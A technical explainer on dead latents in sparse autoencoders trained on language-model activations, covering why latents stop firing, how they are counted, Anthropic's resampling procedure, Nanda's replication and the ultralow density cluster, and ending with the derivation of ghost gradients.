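# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders: resampling, ghost gradients and what replaced them

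## What a sparse autoencoder is and why some of its latents stop firing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to split them into parts that a person can interpret. It has a single hidden layer, whose units, called latents, should each respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. During training, some latents stop responding to any input. In the worst cases, these dead latents make up most of the hidden layer. Since 2023, several groups have looked for ways to prevent latents from dying or to revive them.

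SAEs exist because single neurons are poor units of interpretation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a report from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Under the superposition hypothesis, such neurons arise because a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature a direction in activation space (a weighted mix of neurons). A high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, and any one input involves only a few features, so the overlap between them causes little interference. An SAE is meant to separate these features. It has more latents than the layer has neurons, and training keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given input.

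### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer (the part of the transformer that processes each token separately). They used 8 billion activation vectors and tried dictionary sizes, that is, numbers of latents, from 512 to 131,072. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the SAE computes

$$\bar{x} = x - b_d$$

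$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,\bar{x} + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d\,f + b_d$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ is the encoder vector $w_i$ of latent $i$, the pattern that the latent detects. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. The latent's pre-activation is $z_i = w_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_{e,i}$. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so a latent fires only when its pre-activation is positive.

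The autoencoder subtracts the vector $b_d$ from its input and adds it back to the decoder's output. When subtracted, $b_d$ is called the pre-encoder bias, and it lets the encoder work on deviations from a typical activation instead of on raw values. Bricken and colleagues initialized $b_d$ to the geometric median of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points) and then trained it with the other parameters. They had found in toy models that the bias terms mattered considerably to performance.

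Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared error measures how much of the activation the reconstruction misses. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latent activations, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents that fire on an input, small, but L0 changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no useful gradient. They therefore penalize L1 instead. L1 is an imperfect substitute because it also shrinks every positive activation towards zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

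The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a one-layer model. By then Anthropic weighted each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 to 10 reduced the average L0 from about 100 to 39 to 20 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.131.

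In the 2023 design, every decoder vector has length one. Without a rule like this, an SAE could halve its activations and double its decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who developed SAEs in parallel, fixed the length for the same reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Their SAE was otherwise simpler, with one matrix serving as both encoder and decoder and no pre-encoder bias.

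This example of a forward pass uses two neurons and three latents, and for simplicity each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder vector. Let $x = (3, 1)$ and $b_d = (1, 0)$, so that $\bar{x} = (2, 1)$.

| Latent | Vector | Encoder bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0 |

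The reconstruction is 1.5 times A's vector plus 0.5 times B's vector plus $b_d$, or (2.5, 0.5). The residual, the part the reconstruction misses, is (0.5, 0.5), and the mean squared error is 0.25. L0 is 2 and the activations add up to 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 and the total loss is 0.45.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Latent C did nothing on this input, which is normal, since a good latent is silent on nearly everything. The trouble starts when a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input. Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the residual. The chain rule then gives the gradients for latent $i$ on one input:

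$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = g_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]\,\bar{x}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_{e,i}} = g_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -\frac{2}{n}\,f_i\,r$$

$$\text{where}\quad g_i = \lambda - \frac{2}{n}\,r \cdot d_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$ is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when the latent fires and 0 when it does not. It multiplies the gradients of both the encoder vector and the encoder bias. The decoder vector's gradient contains the activation $f_i$, which is also 0 when the latent is silent. So a latent that is silent on an input gets no update from that input to any of its weights, however badly the SAE reconstructs it. If the latent is silent on all inputs, its weights stay where they were when it died. Even the L1 penalty no longer acts on it, so nothing pushes it further down either.

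A dead ReLU unit in an ordinary deep network can sometimes recover, because the layers before it keep changing and may start to send it inputs that make it fire. An SAE's inputs come from the model under study, which is frozen. A latent's pre-activation is $w_i \cdot x - w_i \cdot b_d + b_{e,i}$, and in a dead latent the only term that training can still change is the one with the pre-encoder bias $b_d$, which keeps learning from the live latents. For latent C to fire on the example input, $b_d$ would have to move by more than 0.9 in the direction opposite to C's encoder vector, and training includes nothing designed to produce that shift.

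Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data. When they froze the bias, latents with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead for the whole run, and when they let it train, such latents came back, slowly. In SAEs without a pre-encoder bias, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, that way back is missing too. (The optimiser adds a small qualification. Adam, the usual choice, averages past gradients and so goes on moving a weight for a while after its gradient has vanished, but for a latent that has just died those leftover steps will usually point further down.)

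### How a latent gets into that state

The factor $g_i$ shows how the L1 penalty can kill a latent. Gradient descent lowers the latent's encoder bias when $g_i$ is positive, which happens whenever the residual along the latent's decoder vector is smaller than $\lambda$. Suppose only latent B's activation varies. The residual along its decoder vector is then $1 - f_B$, so $g_B = \lambda - (1 - f_B)$, and the activation settles at $1 - \lambda$. This is 0.9 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.4 at $\lambda = 0.6$, which is the shrinkage that Gao and colleagues criticize. At $\lambda = 1$ or more, the loss on this input is lowest when B is silent. If the same holds on every input where B used to fire, B dies.

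A modest $\lambda$ can also stop B from firing if another latent learns to cover most of what B contributes, because the residual along B's direction is then smaller. Latents for weak patterns, or for patterns that other latents already reconstruct, are the most vulnerable.

A single update that is too large can do the same damage. If B's pre-activation never exceeds 0.5 on any input and one noisy batch lowers its bias by 0.6, B stops firing on every input from then on. For most parameters, the next gradient corrects an overshoot, but B no longer receives a gradient. Because latents that die this way don't recover, even rare overshoots add up over a long run.

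Dead latents have causes other than the sparsity penalty, although *A note on ghost grads*, a short online explainer of one of the later remedies, attributes them to it. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs without an L1 penalty and still found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures. Some latents are dead before training begins because the average activation of the model under study keeps their pre-activations below zero. Simon and colleagues traced this cause in detail.

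Bricken and colleagues named five influences on the number of dead latents, and said that there were others:

- a learning rate that is too high
- a batch size that is too low
- redundant data, meaning too many tokens from the same text or repeated passes over the same dataset
- too many training steps
- the choice of optimiser

Most of the list fits the ratchet. High learning rates cause large steps, small batches cause noisy ones, and a batch full of tokens from a few texts behaves like a smaller batch. More training steps give a latent more chances to die. But the list comes from experience, and Bricken and colleagues said they had not run rigorous ablations for their design choices. Simon and colleagues later confirmed part of it, finding that large learning rates or heavy sparsity penalties killed latents even in SAEs that had started with none dead.

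### What dead latents cost

Most obviously, dead latents waste computing time. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, and a standard implementation multiplies every encoder vector with every input whether or not the latent ever fires. The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* made the same point and reported that the dead share grows with the size of the SAE and can easily pass 50% in very large ones, even with resampling, Anthropic's 2023 method of resetting dead latents during training.

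Dead latents also leave the SAE with a smaller working dictionary than intended. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working latents, and if the others died early, most of the computation in its training run was wasted. Gao and colleagues also found substantially worse reconstruction when many latents died. Simon and colleagues add that each remaining latent may have to represent several concepts, which would bring back the superposition the SAE was meant to remove.

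A dead latent is not the worst outcome, since it adds nothing false to the reconstruction and users of the SAE can delete it after training. Bricken and colleagues wrote that ideally every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. They were more concerned about a group in between, the ultralow density cluster, whose latents fire about once in ten million tokens and almost never have an interpretation. They described these latents as effectively dead, although a count of dead latents can miss them. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

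### How researchers count them

Because a latent can't be checked against every possible input, researchers call it dead if it has not fired over some stated number of inputs. That number varies widely between papers. Bricken and colleagues looked back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activation vectors each, about 102 million in all. Anthropic used 2 million tokens in January 2024 and 10 million samples by April. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues then adopted a threshold of 10 million tokens. Simon and colleagues test finished SAEs on 100,000 held-out examples.

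Suppose a latent from the ultralow density cluster fires at random, once in ten million inputs. The chance that it does not fire during the window, and so counts as dead, is as follows.

| Source | Inputs without firing | Chance of counting as dead |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | about 102 million | under 0.01% |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | 2 million | 82% |
| Anthropic, April 2024; Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 37% |
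| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 | 99% |

The same SAE, with the same weights, could therefore have a low share of dead latents under the 2023 rule and a high share under the January 2024 rule. The October 2023 and January 2024 cut-offs were used to choose which latents to treat during training, whereas Templeton and colleagues counted dead latents once, at the end.

A fixed window is also a stricter test for a larger dictionary. With fewer than 300 latents active per token, the average latent in the 34-million-latent SAE can fire at most about 90 times in 10 million tokens, against nearly 2,900 times in the 1-million-latent SAE. The window could therefore miss many real but rare features in the larger SAE, so some of the 65% of its latents counted as dead may just fire very rarely. A short window does less harm in small dictionaries. Simon and colleagues, whose SAEs mostly had 8,192 latents,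 found that the share of dead latents levelled off by about 100,000 examples.

Other papers use units that do not convert. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) uses a window of 1,000 training steps, whose length depends on the batch size, and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses one pass through the training data, whose length depends on the dataset. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, tests for dead latents over 1 million samples, and some of the latents counted as dead do still fire, but too rarely to appear in that window.

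## 2022 to 2023: early reports of dead latents and Anthropic's resampling procedure

Some researchers at first used dead latents to estimate how large an SAE should be. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* appeared in December 2022, ten months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, did not know how many features a real model represents, so they began with artificial data whose features they chose. For the features, they drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and they built each data point from about five of them.

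Sharkey and his co-authors called a latent dead if it had not fired in the last 500 batches of 256 inputs (128,000 inputs). SAEs with no more latents than true features almost never had dead latents, and more appeared as the dictionary and the L1 coefficient grew. The 512-latent SAE had none up to a coefficient of 0.177, which lies within the range (roughly 0.03 to 0.3) where SAEs recovered the true directions best. A surplus latent can only copy a feature that another latent already represents, and they expected the L1 penalty to kill all but the most accurate copy. On real data, the appearance of dead latents might therefore be a sign that the dictionary had become large enough.

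When they tried this on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, no latents died, even in an SAE with 102,400 of them. Taken at face value, this meant the model represented more than 100,000 features, though they attached heavy warnings to that figure. Sharkey later regretted publishing it. He strongly suspected that the SAEs had trained for too short a time, and he called it silly to have divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents. That division made the penalty on each latent in the largest SAE 200 times weaker than in a 512-latent SAE with the same coefficient. Since the L1 penalty is one of the main causes of dead latents, their absence may be due more to the loss function than to the language model.

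In *Minor sparse coding update*, slides on work from January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge still used the count of dead latents as a diagnostic. They made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and switched to a tiny language model. The real and artificial results looked more alike with this model. They also described 31 randomly chosen latents, but could not tell whether one of them was dead.

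The diagnostic works only if latents die because nothing is left for them to represent. But a latent can also die from one oversized update, or because the sparsity penalty pushes its activations to zero before it has learned anything. In both cases the SAE loses capacity it could have used. Anthropic's procedure assumes that latents die in these ways.

### Restarting latents from data

A simple way to revive a latent is to give it new weights, which then have to be chosen. Sharkey and his co-authors had listed better initialisation among the next steps in their slides and marked it as done by Pierre Peigné, whom Sharkey supervised in a research training programme. SAEs usually start from random decoder vectors, but Peigné took the initial vectors from the data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, which appeared on 23 September 2023.

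On artificial data this gave the SAE a head start. Peigné measured how closely each true feature matched its nearest decoder vector, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average at the start of training was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.3 for random vectors. The advantage mostly disappeared later, and the best variants reached 0.99 only about 10% sooner. Peigné suspected that common features dominate an input vector and obscure its rare ones, which an SAE learns most slowly.

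In the comments, Logan Riggs, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, was more interested in using the idea on dead latents during training. He suggested resetting them to the inputs that the SAE reconstructed worst. Peigné liked this but wanted to extract the rare features from those inputs first instead of copying the inputs whole. Riggs also noted that with many latents to reset at once, the worst inputs might all share one missing feature, which the SAE would then learn many times over. He wondered about clustering the worst inputs and drawing from each cluster.

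Anthropic published its own version of resampling on 4 October 2023, eleven days after Peigné's post, and credited it to Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton. The procedure copies inputs whole, as Riggs had suggested, but chooses them at random, which reduces the duplication he worried about.

### The six steps

Bricken and colleagues trained each SAE for 1 million training steps, with 8,192 activation vectors per step. They resampled dead latents with the procedure below, and they explain its aim and the reason for step 5. The other reasons given follow from how an SAE works.

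1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in any of the previous 12,500 steps. The window covers about 102 million inputs, so a latent for a rare but real pattern has plenty of chances to fire. Because the checks are two windows apart, a latent that has just been through a reset also gets 12,500 steps to settle before the next window opens.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random subset of 819,200 inputs, the equivalent of 100 batches. This finds the inputs that the current SAE handles badly, and it gives the dead latents a large pool to draw from.
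3. Give each of these inputs a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. Squaring favours the worst inputs more strongly than the loss itself would, while the random draw still leaves the others a chance.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length one, as this design requires, and make it the latent's decoder vector. A latent that points at a badly reconstructed input can reduce the error on that input as soon as it fires.
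5. Use the same input as the latent's encoder vector, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero. The new bias lets the latent fire again. The short encoder vector keeps its activation small, so that it disturbs the rest of the SAE as little as possible.
6. Reset the values that the Adam optimiser stores for every changed weight and bias. Adam scales its updates by running averages of past gradients, and the stored averages belong to the old weights. After 12,500 steps without a gradient they have almost vanished at Adam's usual settings, so this step is probably more of a precaution.

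For example, under the sampling rule in step 3, if four inputs have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squared losses add up to 30.

| Loss | Squared loss | Probability | Probability without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 13.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 16 | 53.3% | 40% |

The worst input is 16 times as likely to be chosen as the best one, but nearly half of the draws go to the other three.

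The rule also bears on Riggs's worry, because it spreads the dead latents out. It can still give one pattern far more latents than it needs, though, and some of the duplicates may die again. Suppose that 1% of the 819,200 inputs, about 8,200, share a pattern that no latent represents, and that each has four times the loss of each remaining input. If 1,000 dead latents were each reset to one of the highest-loss inputs, all 1,000 would end up on that pattern. Sampling inputs in proportion to squared loss would put about 139 there, and sampling in proportion to loss would put about 39 there.

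### One reset, worked through

The two-neuron example from the previous section shows how steps 4 and 5 affect the loss. In that example, the input was (3, 1), the bias $b_d$ was (1, 0) and latent C was inactive. The reconstruction was (2.5, 0.5), and the total loss was 0.45 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose C is dead and the procedure draws this input for it. The centred input, (2, 1), has length 2.24, so C's new decoder vector is (0.89, 0.45). The live latents' encoder vectors have length 1, so C's new encoder vector has length 0.2, and it points the same way as the decoder vector. C's pre-activation is 0.2 × 2.24, or 0.45, so with a bias of zero C now fires. It adds (0.4, 0.2) to the reconstruction, which becomes (2.9, 0.7). The mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the L1 penalty rises from 0.2 to 0.245, and the total loss drops to about 0.295.

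If C's encoder vector had length 1 instead, C would fire at 2.24 and add (2, 1). The reconstruction would overshoot to (4.5, 1.5), and the loss would rise to 1.67, almost four times what it was before the reset. The live latents already cover most of this input, and the factor of 0.2 prevents C from adding all of it a second time.

C also gets a gradient again. Its factor $g_i$, whose sign determines whether training lowers or raises a latent's bias, is now $0.1 - 0.22 = -0.12$. Because $g_i$ is negative, gradient descent raises C's bias, and C fires more strongly on this input.

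The example subtracts $b_d$ from the input before copying it. Bricken and colleagues do not specify whether they did this, and it can matter a lot. Suppose that $b_d$ is (10, 0) and the input is (10, 1). The centred vector, (0, 1), contains only the input's difference from the average. The uncentred vector, scaled to length one, is (0.995, 0.0995), which points almost entirely along the average activation. Because the encoder still works on centred inputs, a latent with this vector would barely respond to the input it came from. It would respond four times as strongly to (10.5, −1), whose second entry has the opposite sign. When the average activation is large, uncentred resampling would therefore point all the reset latents in nearly the same direction.

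They also don't specify whether the loss in steps 2 and 3 is the reconstruction error alone or includes the L1 penalty. If it includes the penalty, inputs that strongly activate many latents become more likely to be chosen as seeds, even when the SAE reconstructs them well.

Resetting a latent to a copy of a whole input has two other weaknesses. The first, which Peigné raised, is that most of the input consists of features that other latents already represent, and training has to remove these before the new latent represents the missing one. The second is that the reset latent starts with a bias of zero. Live latents usually have a negative bias, which keeps them inactive unless an input matches them well. A reset latent fires on every input that has any positive overlap with its encoder vector, which could be a large share of the data. Each activation is small, but hundreds of reset latents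 firing at once could add up to a large error.

### The evidence that resampling helps

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling dead latents worked better than leaving them alone or giving them new random weights from the standard initialisation (Kaiming uniform). Resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable. They relate this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well because some part of it happens to start with good weights. On that view, each reset gives a latent another chance at a good starting direction.

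They published no figures for these comparisons. They made their changes to the standard autoencoder at different times, and the changes can affect one another, so they offered "intuition and anecdotal evidence" for each one instead of rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). They listed the changes roughly from most to least important, with resampling below the pre-encoder bias and the decision to let encoder and decoder weights differ.

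The comparison with random weights also changes the latent's direction, the length of its encoder vector and its bias all at once. Bricken and colleagues call the last two crucial, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pointing latents at badly reconstructed inputs and how much from starting them with short encoder vectors and zero biases. Random directions with the same encoder length and bias would have been a fairer baseline.

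Resampling still caused the loss to jump at each reset, and training diverged when Anthropic's researchers reset latents too often. They expected that better procedures existed and said they were still looking for them.

Resets stopped at step 100,000, a tenth of the way through training, and Bricken and colleagues do not say why. One reason may be that resets made the loss jump, and a late reset leaves little time to recover. But the last check covered only the steps since 87,500, so a latent that fired even once after that step could no longer be reset. For more than nine tenths of the run, any latent that died stayed dead unless drift in the pre-encoder bias happened to revive it.

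Even so, few latents were dead at the end of training in A/1, the SAE that Anthropic studied most closely. Of its 4,096 latents, 4% were dead, and another 7% belonged to the ultralow density cluster, according to Neel Nanda. Without a published figure for the same SAE trained without resampling, it is hard to know how much the procedure helped. A/1 is also small, and Anthropic later reported far higher shares of dead latents in very large SAEs trained with resampling.

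### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues used a latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, to count the latents that were probably interpretable, rather than counting every latent that fired. They plotted a histogram of the densities in each SAE on a logarithmic scale, and many of these histograms had two peaks. In an SAE called A/16, one peak was the ultralow density cluster and the other was at around one token in 100,000, though they thought this second peak might really be two, with one of them at around one in 1,000. From what they had seen, almost all latents in this denser group were interpretable.

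They therefore judged changes to the training method partly by how many latents ended up in the denser group. Their claim that resampling yields more interpretable latents relies on this count, which they describe as a decent proxy for interpretability and support with anecdotes.

In small early experiments, density alone separated the two groups perfectly. In SAEs with many latents and a large L1 coefficient, the groups often overlapped, so Bricken and colleagues also measured the encoder bias and the dot product of the encoder and decoder vectors. A latent that detects and reconstructs the same pattern should have encoder and decoder vectors that point in similar directions.

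Anthropic's researchers believed that the cluster of rarely firing latents was an artifact of SAE training and did not correspond to anything in the language model, but they didn't know what caused it. More of its latents died completely as training continued. Resampling did little about the cluster directly, because a latent in it almost always fires at least once during the 12,500-step window and so isn't resampled.

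### Nanda's replication

Alongside the paper, Neel Nanda published a replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). His language model had 2,048 neurons in its MLP layer and used GELU activations. His SAE had 16,384 latents and trained on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one GPU. The main result held up, as six of the first eight latents he checked outside the ultralow group seemed interpretable.

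His resampling was simpler than Anthropic's. Every 120 million tokens, he gave new random weights to any latent that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. He chose this rule because he had few truly dead latents and the very rare ones seemed uninterpretable. He pointed out that the rule would also stop the SAE from learning features that really are that rare.

| | Bricken and colleagues (A/1) | Nanda |
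|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the MLP layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Which latents get a reset | those silent for about 102 million inputs | those firing on fewer than 1 token in 100,000 |
| When | four times, in the first tenth of training | every 120 million tokens |
| New weights | copied from a badly reconstructed input | random |
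| Dead at the end | 4% | none |
| Ultralow density | 7% | about 60% |

The latents in his ultralow group, which fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, contributed very little. The SAE's reconstructions preserved 92% of the MLP layer's contribution to the language model's predictions, and 91% without these latents.

Nanda suggested that his simpler resets might explain the difference from A/1. That would fit the report by Bricken and colleagues that random weights work less well than resampling, and the fact that most of Nanda's latents were still in the ultralow group after more than a dozen rounds of random resets. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reset method, because the two SAEs differ in almost every row of the table and Nanda also had a bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift away from one.

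The resets also stopped working before training ended. Nanda's code reset latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, but at around 1.6 billion tokens the rare latents began to fire more often, and many rose above that threshold. By 2 billion tokens, most fired on between one token in 30,000 and one in 10,000. Nanda could not explain this change.

He also found that the encoder vectors of the ultralow latents were nearly identical, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average (1 means the same direction). On one input, 95% of these latents fired together. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in widely different directions. When he trained another SAE from a different random seed, the average encoder vector of its ultralow latents had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that of the first SAE.

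SAEs trained with different seeds agreed on the direction, which suggested to Nanda that it reflected something real in the language model. He looked at the texts that activated it most, its effect on the model's predictions and its relation to the average MLP activation, but could not interpret it. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the direction. That SAE also formed an ultralow cluster, with a new shared direction.

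A reader commented under the post that these latents were dying but not yet dead. A useless latent loses a little activity each time it fires, because the L1 penalty dominates its gradient. As it fires less often, it also gets fewer updates, so it takes a very long time to die completely. The encoder direction that makes a latent fire least often depends on the data and is the same for every latent, which would explain why they all converge on it. If training forbids that direction, they converge on the next best one, as in Nanda's experiment with perpendicular weights.

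Nanda found the argument persuasive, but it predicts that the latents should keep firing less often, and his had become more active late in training. The reader also noticed that the ultralow latents in Nanda's SAE lacked the unusually negative biases that Anthropic's had and that one would expect in latents close to dying.

### Anthropic's explanation of the shared direction

Anthropic returned to the question in *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a short note by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan in the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. By then the cluster had become an obstacle to larger SAEs, because most latents in very wide SAEs ended up in it.

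Templeton, Batson and Henighan traced the shared direction to a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The ultralow latents put almost all of their encoder weight on these neurons. Nearly all the other latents give these neurons similar weights, but useful latents also have large weights on other neurons.

The pre-encoder bias explains why training puts weight on those neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 0.1 on every input and the matching entry of $b_d$ is 0.4. After the subtraction, the encoder receives about −0.3 from this neuron. A weight of 2 on it adds about −0.6 to the latent's pre-activation on every input, which has nearly the same effect as lowering the latent's bias by 0.6. The neuron gives the latent almost no information about the input, but the weight on it is a second way for training to make the latent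 fire less.

Gradient descent finds this second way without any special term in the loss. When the latent fires, the gradient for its encoder vector is $g_i\,\bar{x}$, and $g_i$ is positive when a stronger activation would increase the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient, so when $g_i$ is positive, the update raises the weight at this neuron, where $\bar{x}$ is −0.3. The latent's other weights shrink, because it fires mostly on inputs that match them. After many updates, little remains except the weights on the weakly active neurons.

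Every latent receives the same fixed offsets from these neurons, so all the failing latents develop the same pattern of weights. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds should also learn similar values of $b_d$ and so have similar offsets, which would explain the match Nanda found between seeds. Nothing comparable pushes the decoder vectors in a common direction. The February note describes them as indistinguishable from random, as one would expect if these latents never learned to reconstruct anything.

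This account agrees with the reader's suggestion that the direction suppresses firing, and explains how. It fits Nanda's observations less well. He had reported that the direction was spread over many neurons and unrelated to the average MLP activation, whereas Anthropic attributes it to a few neurons and to a bias that starts near the centre of the data. The details may differ in his model, which used GELU. Templeton, Batson and Henighan said they had confirmed some implications of their account on larger models but did not describe the experiments, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the issue's contents like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

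They concluded that the cluster was another result of the L1 penalty killing latents before they learn a useful direction, which they called "a constant struggle when training sparse autoencoders". On this account, ultralow and dead latents are two stages of the same failure, and resampling acts only on the dead ones.

### Why counting dead latents is not enough

By a count of dead latents alone, Nanda's SAE looks better than A/1, although A/1 wasted a far smaller share of its dictionary.

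The number of dead latents can also rise without the SAE losing anything of value. Ultralow-density latents die with longer training, so an SAE may have more dead latents after 2 million steps than after 1 million. Bricken and colleagues gave this as a reason for tracking the number of latents in the denser group.

Resets also lower the count of dead latents directly. A latent with new weights and a bias of zero fires on many inputs straight away, so it no longer counts as dead, even if it never learns a useful pattern. A low count soon after a reset is therefore weak evidence that the reset worked, and a fair comparison between methods has to wait until the reset latents have either learned a pattern or stopped firing.

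The split of useless latents between dead and ultralow can also vary between language models. When Nanda trained SAEs on a two-layer model with the same settings, he got truly dead latents and fairly few ultralow ones. One of those SAEs, probably the one for the final layer, had no dead latents either. He had also switched from MLP neuron activations to the layer's output, so he could not tell whether that or the change of model was responsible.

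Density avoids some of these problems but needs a cut-off, and one that suits one SAE may not suit another. Nanda classed latents that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000 as ultralow. In Anthropic's A/16, the group that Bricken and colleagues considered interpretable has a peak at around one in 100,000, so Nanda's cut-off would class many of its useful latents as ultralow. Bricken and colleagues also found rarer features as they trained larger dictionaries, so a fixed cut-off becomes less reliable as SAEs grow.

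## January 2024: how ghost gradients work

Resampling abruptly resets dead latents a few times during a run, and they get almost no training between resets. In the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed a way to train dead latents at every step. Their method, ghost gradients (or ghost grads), sends each input through the dead latents a second time, with an activation function whose slope is never zero, and trains them to predict the residual, the part of the input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The output of this second pass never enters the real reconstruction, so the dead latents can learn without adding errors to it, and the loss does not jump as it does after a reset.

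### The extra loss, step by step

1. Run the SAE as usual. Compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ and the main reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \frac{1}{n}\lVert r\rVert^2$.
2. Take the set $D$ of dead latents, which for Jermyn and Templeton meant latents that had not fired for 2 million tokens. Replace ReLU with an exponential for these latents and add up their decoder vectors:

$$h = \sum_{i \in D} e^{z_i}\, d_i$$

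3. Scale this output to half the length of the residual. The scale factor $s$ is a constant in the backward pass, so no gradient flows through it:

$$u = s\,h, \qquad s = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{2\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

4. Compute the mean squared error between the residual and the scaled output:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\lVert r - u\rVert^2$$

5. Multiply $E$ by $c = \mathcal{L}_{rec}/E$, which makes it equal to the main reconstruction loss. The main loss is a constant in this step.
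6. Add the result to the total loss.

With $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ (for "stop gradient") around everything the backward pass holds constant, the whole method is

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L} + \mathrm{sg}[c]\;\frac{1}{n}\,\Big\lVert r - \mathrm{sg}[s]\sum_{i\in D} e^{z_i} d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The added term always equals the main reconstruction loss by construction, however well or badly the dead latents predict the residual, so only its gradient matters.

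In the two-neuron example from the earlier sections, the residual was (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, and the main reconstruction loss was 0.25. Latent C, with decoder vector (−0.6, 0.8), had a pre-activation of −0.9. Its exponential activation is 0.41, so if C is the only dead latent, $h$ is (−0.24, 0.33). Multiplying $h$ by $s = 0.87$ gives $u$ = (−0.21, 0.28), which is half as long as the residual. The error $E$ is 0.277, $c$ is 0.90, and the added term is 0.25.

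### The gradients on a dead latent

Because the exponential is its own derivative and $s$ is a constant, raising $z_i$ slightly changes $u$ in the direction $d_i$ at the rate $a_i = s\,e^{z_i}$, the latent's scaled activation. If the residual is also a constant, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{2c}{n}\,a_i\,(r-u)\cdot d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial d_i} = -\frac{2c}{n}\,a_i\,(r-u)$$

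The encoder bias receives the first gradient unchanged, and the encoder vector receives it multiplied by the centred input $\bar{x}$. In these formulas, $a_i$, which is always positive, replaces the activation $f_i$ from the ordinary loss. They do not include the L1 penalty.

The backward pass must treat $s$ as a constant. With one dead latent, $s$ shrinks by the same factor as the exponential grows, so their product doesn't change. If gradient also flowed through $s$, the pre-activation would therefore get no gradient.

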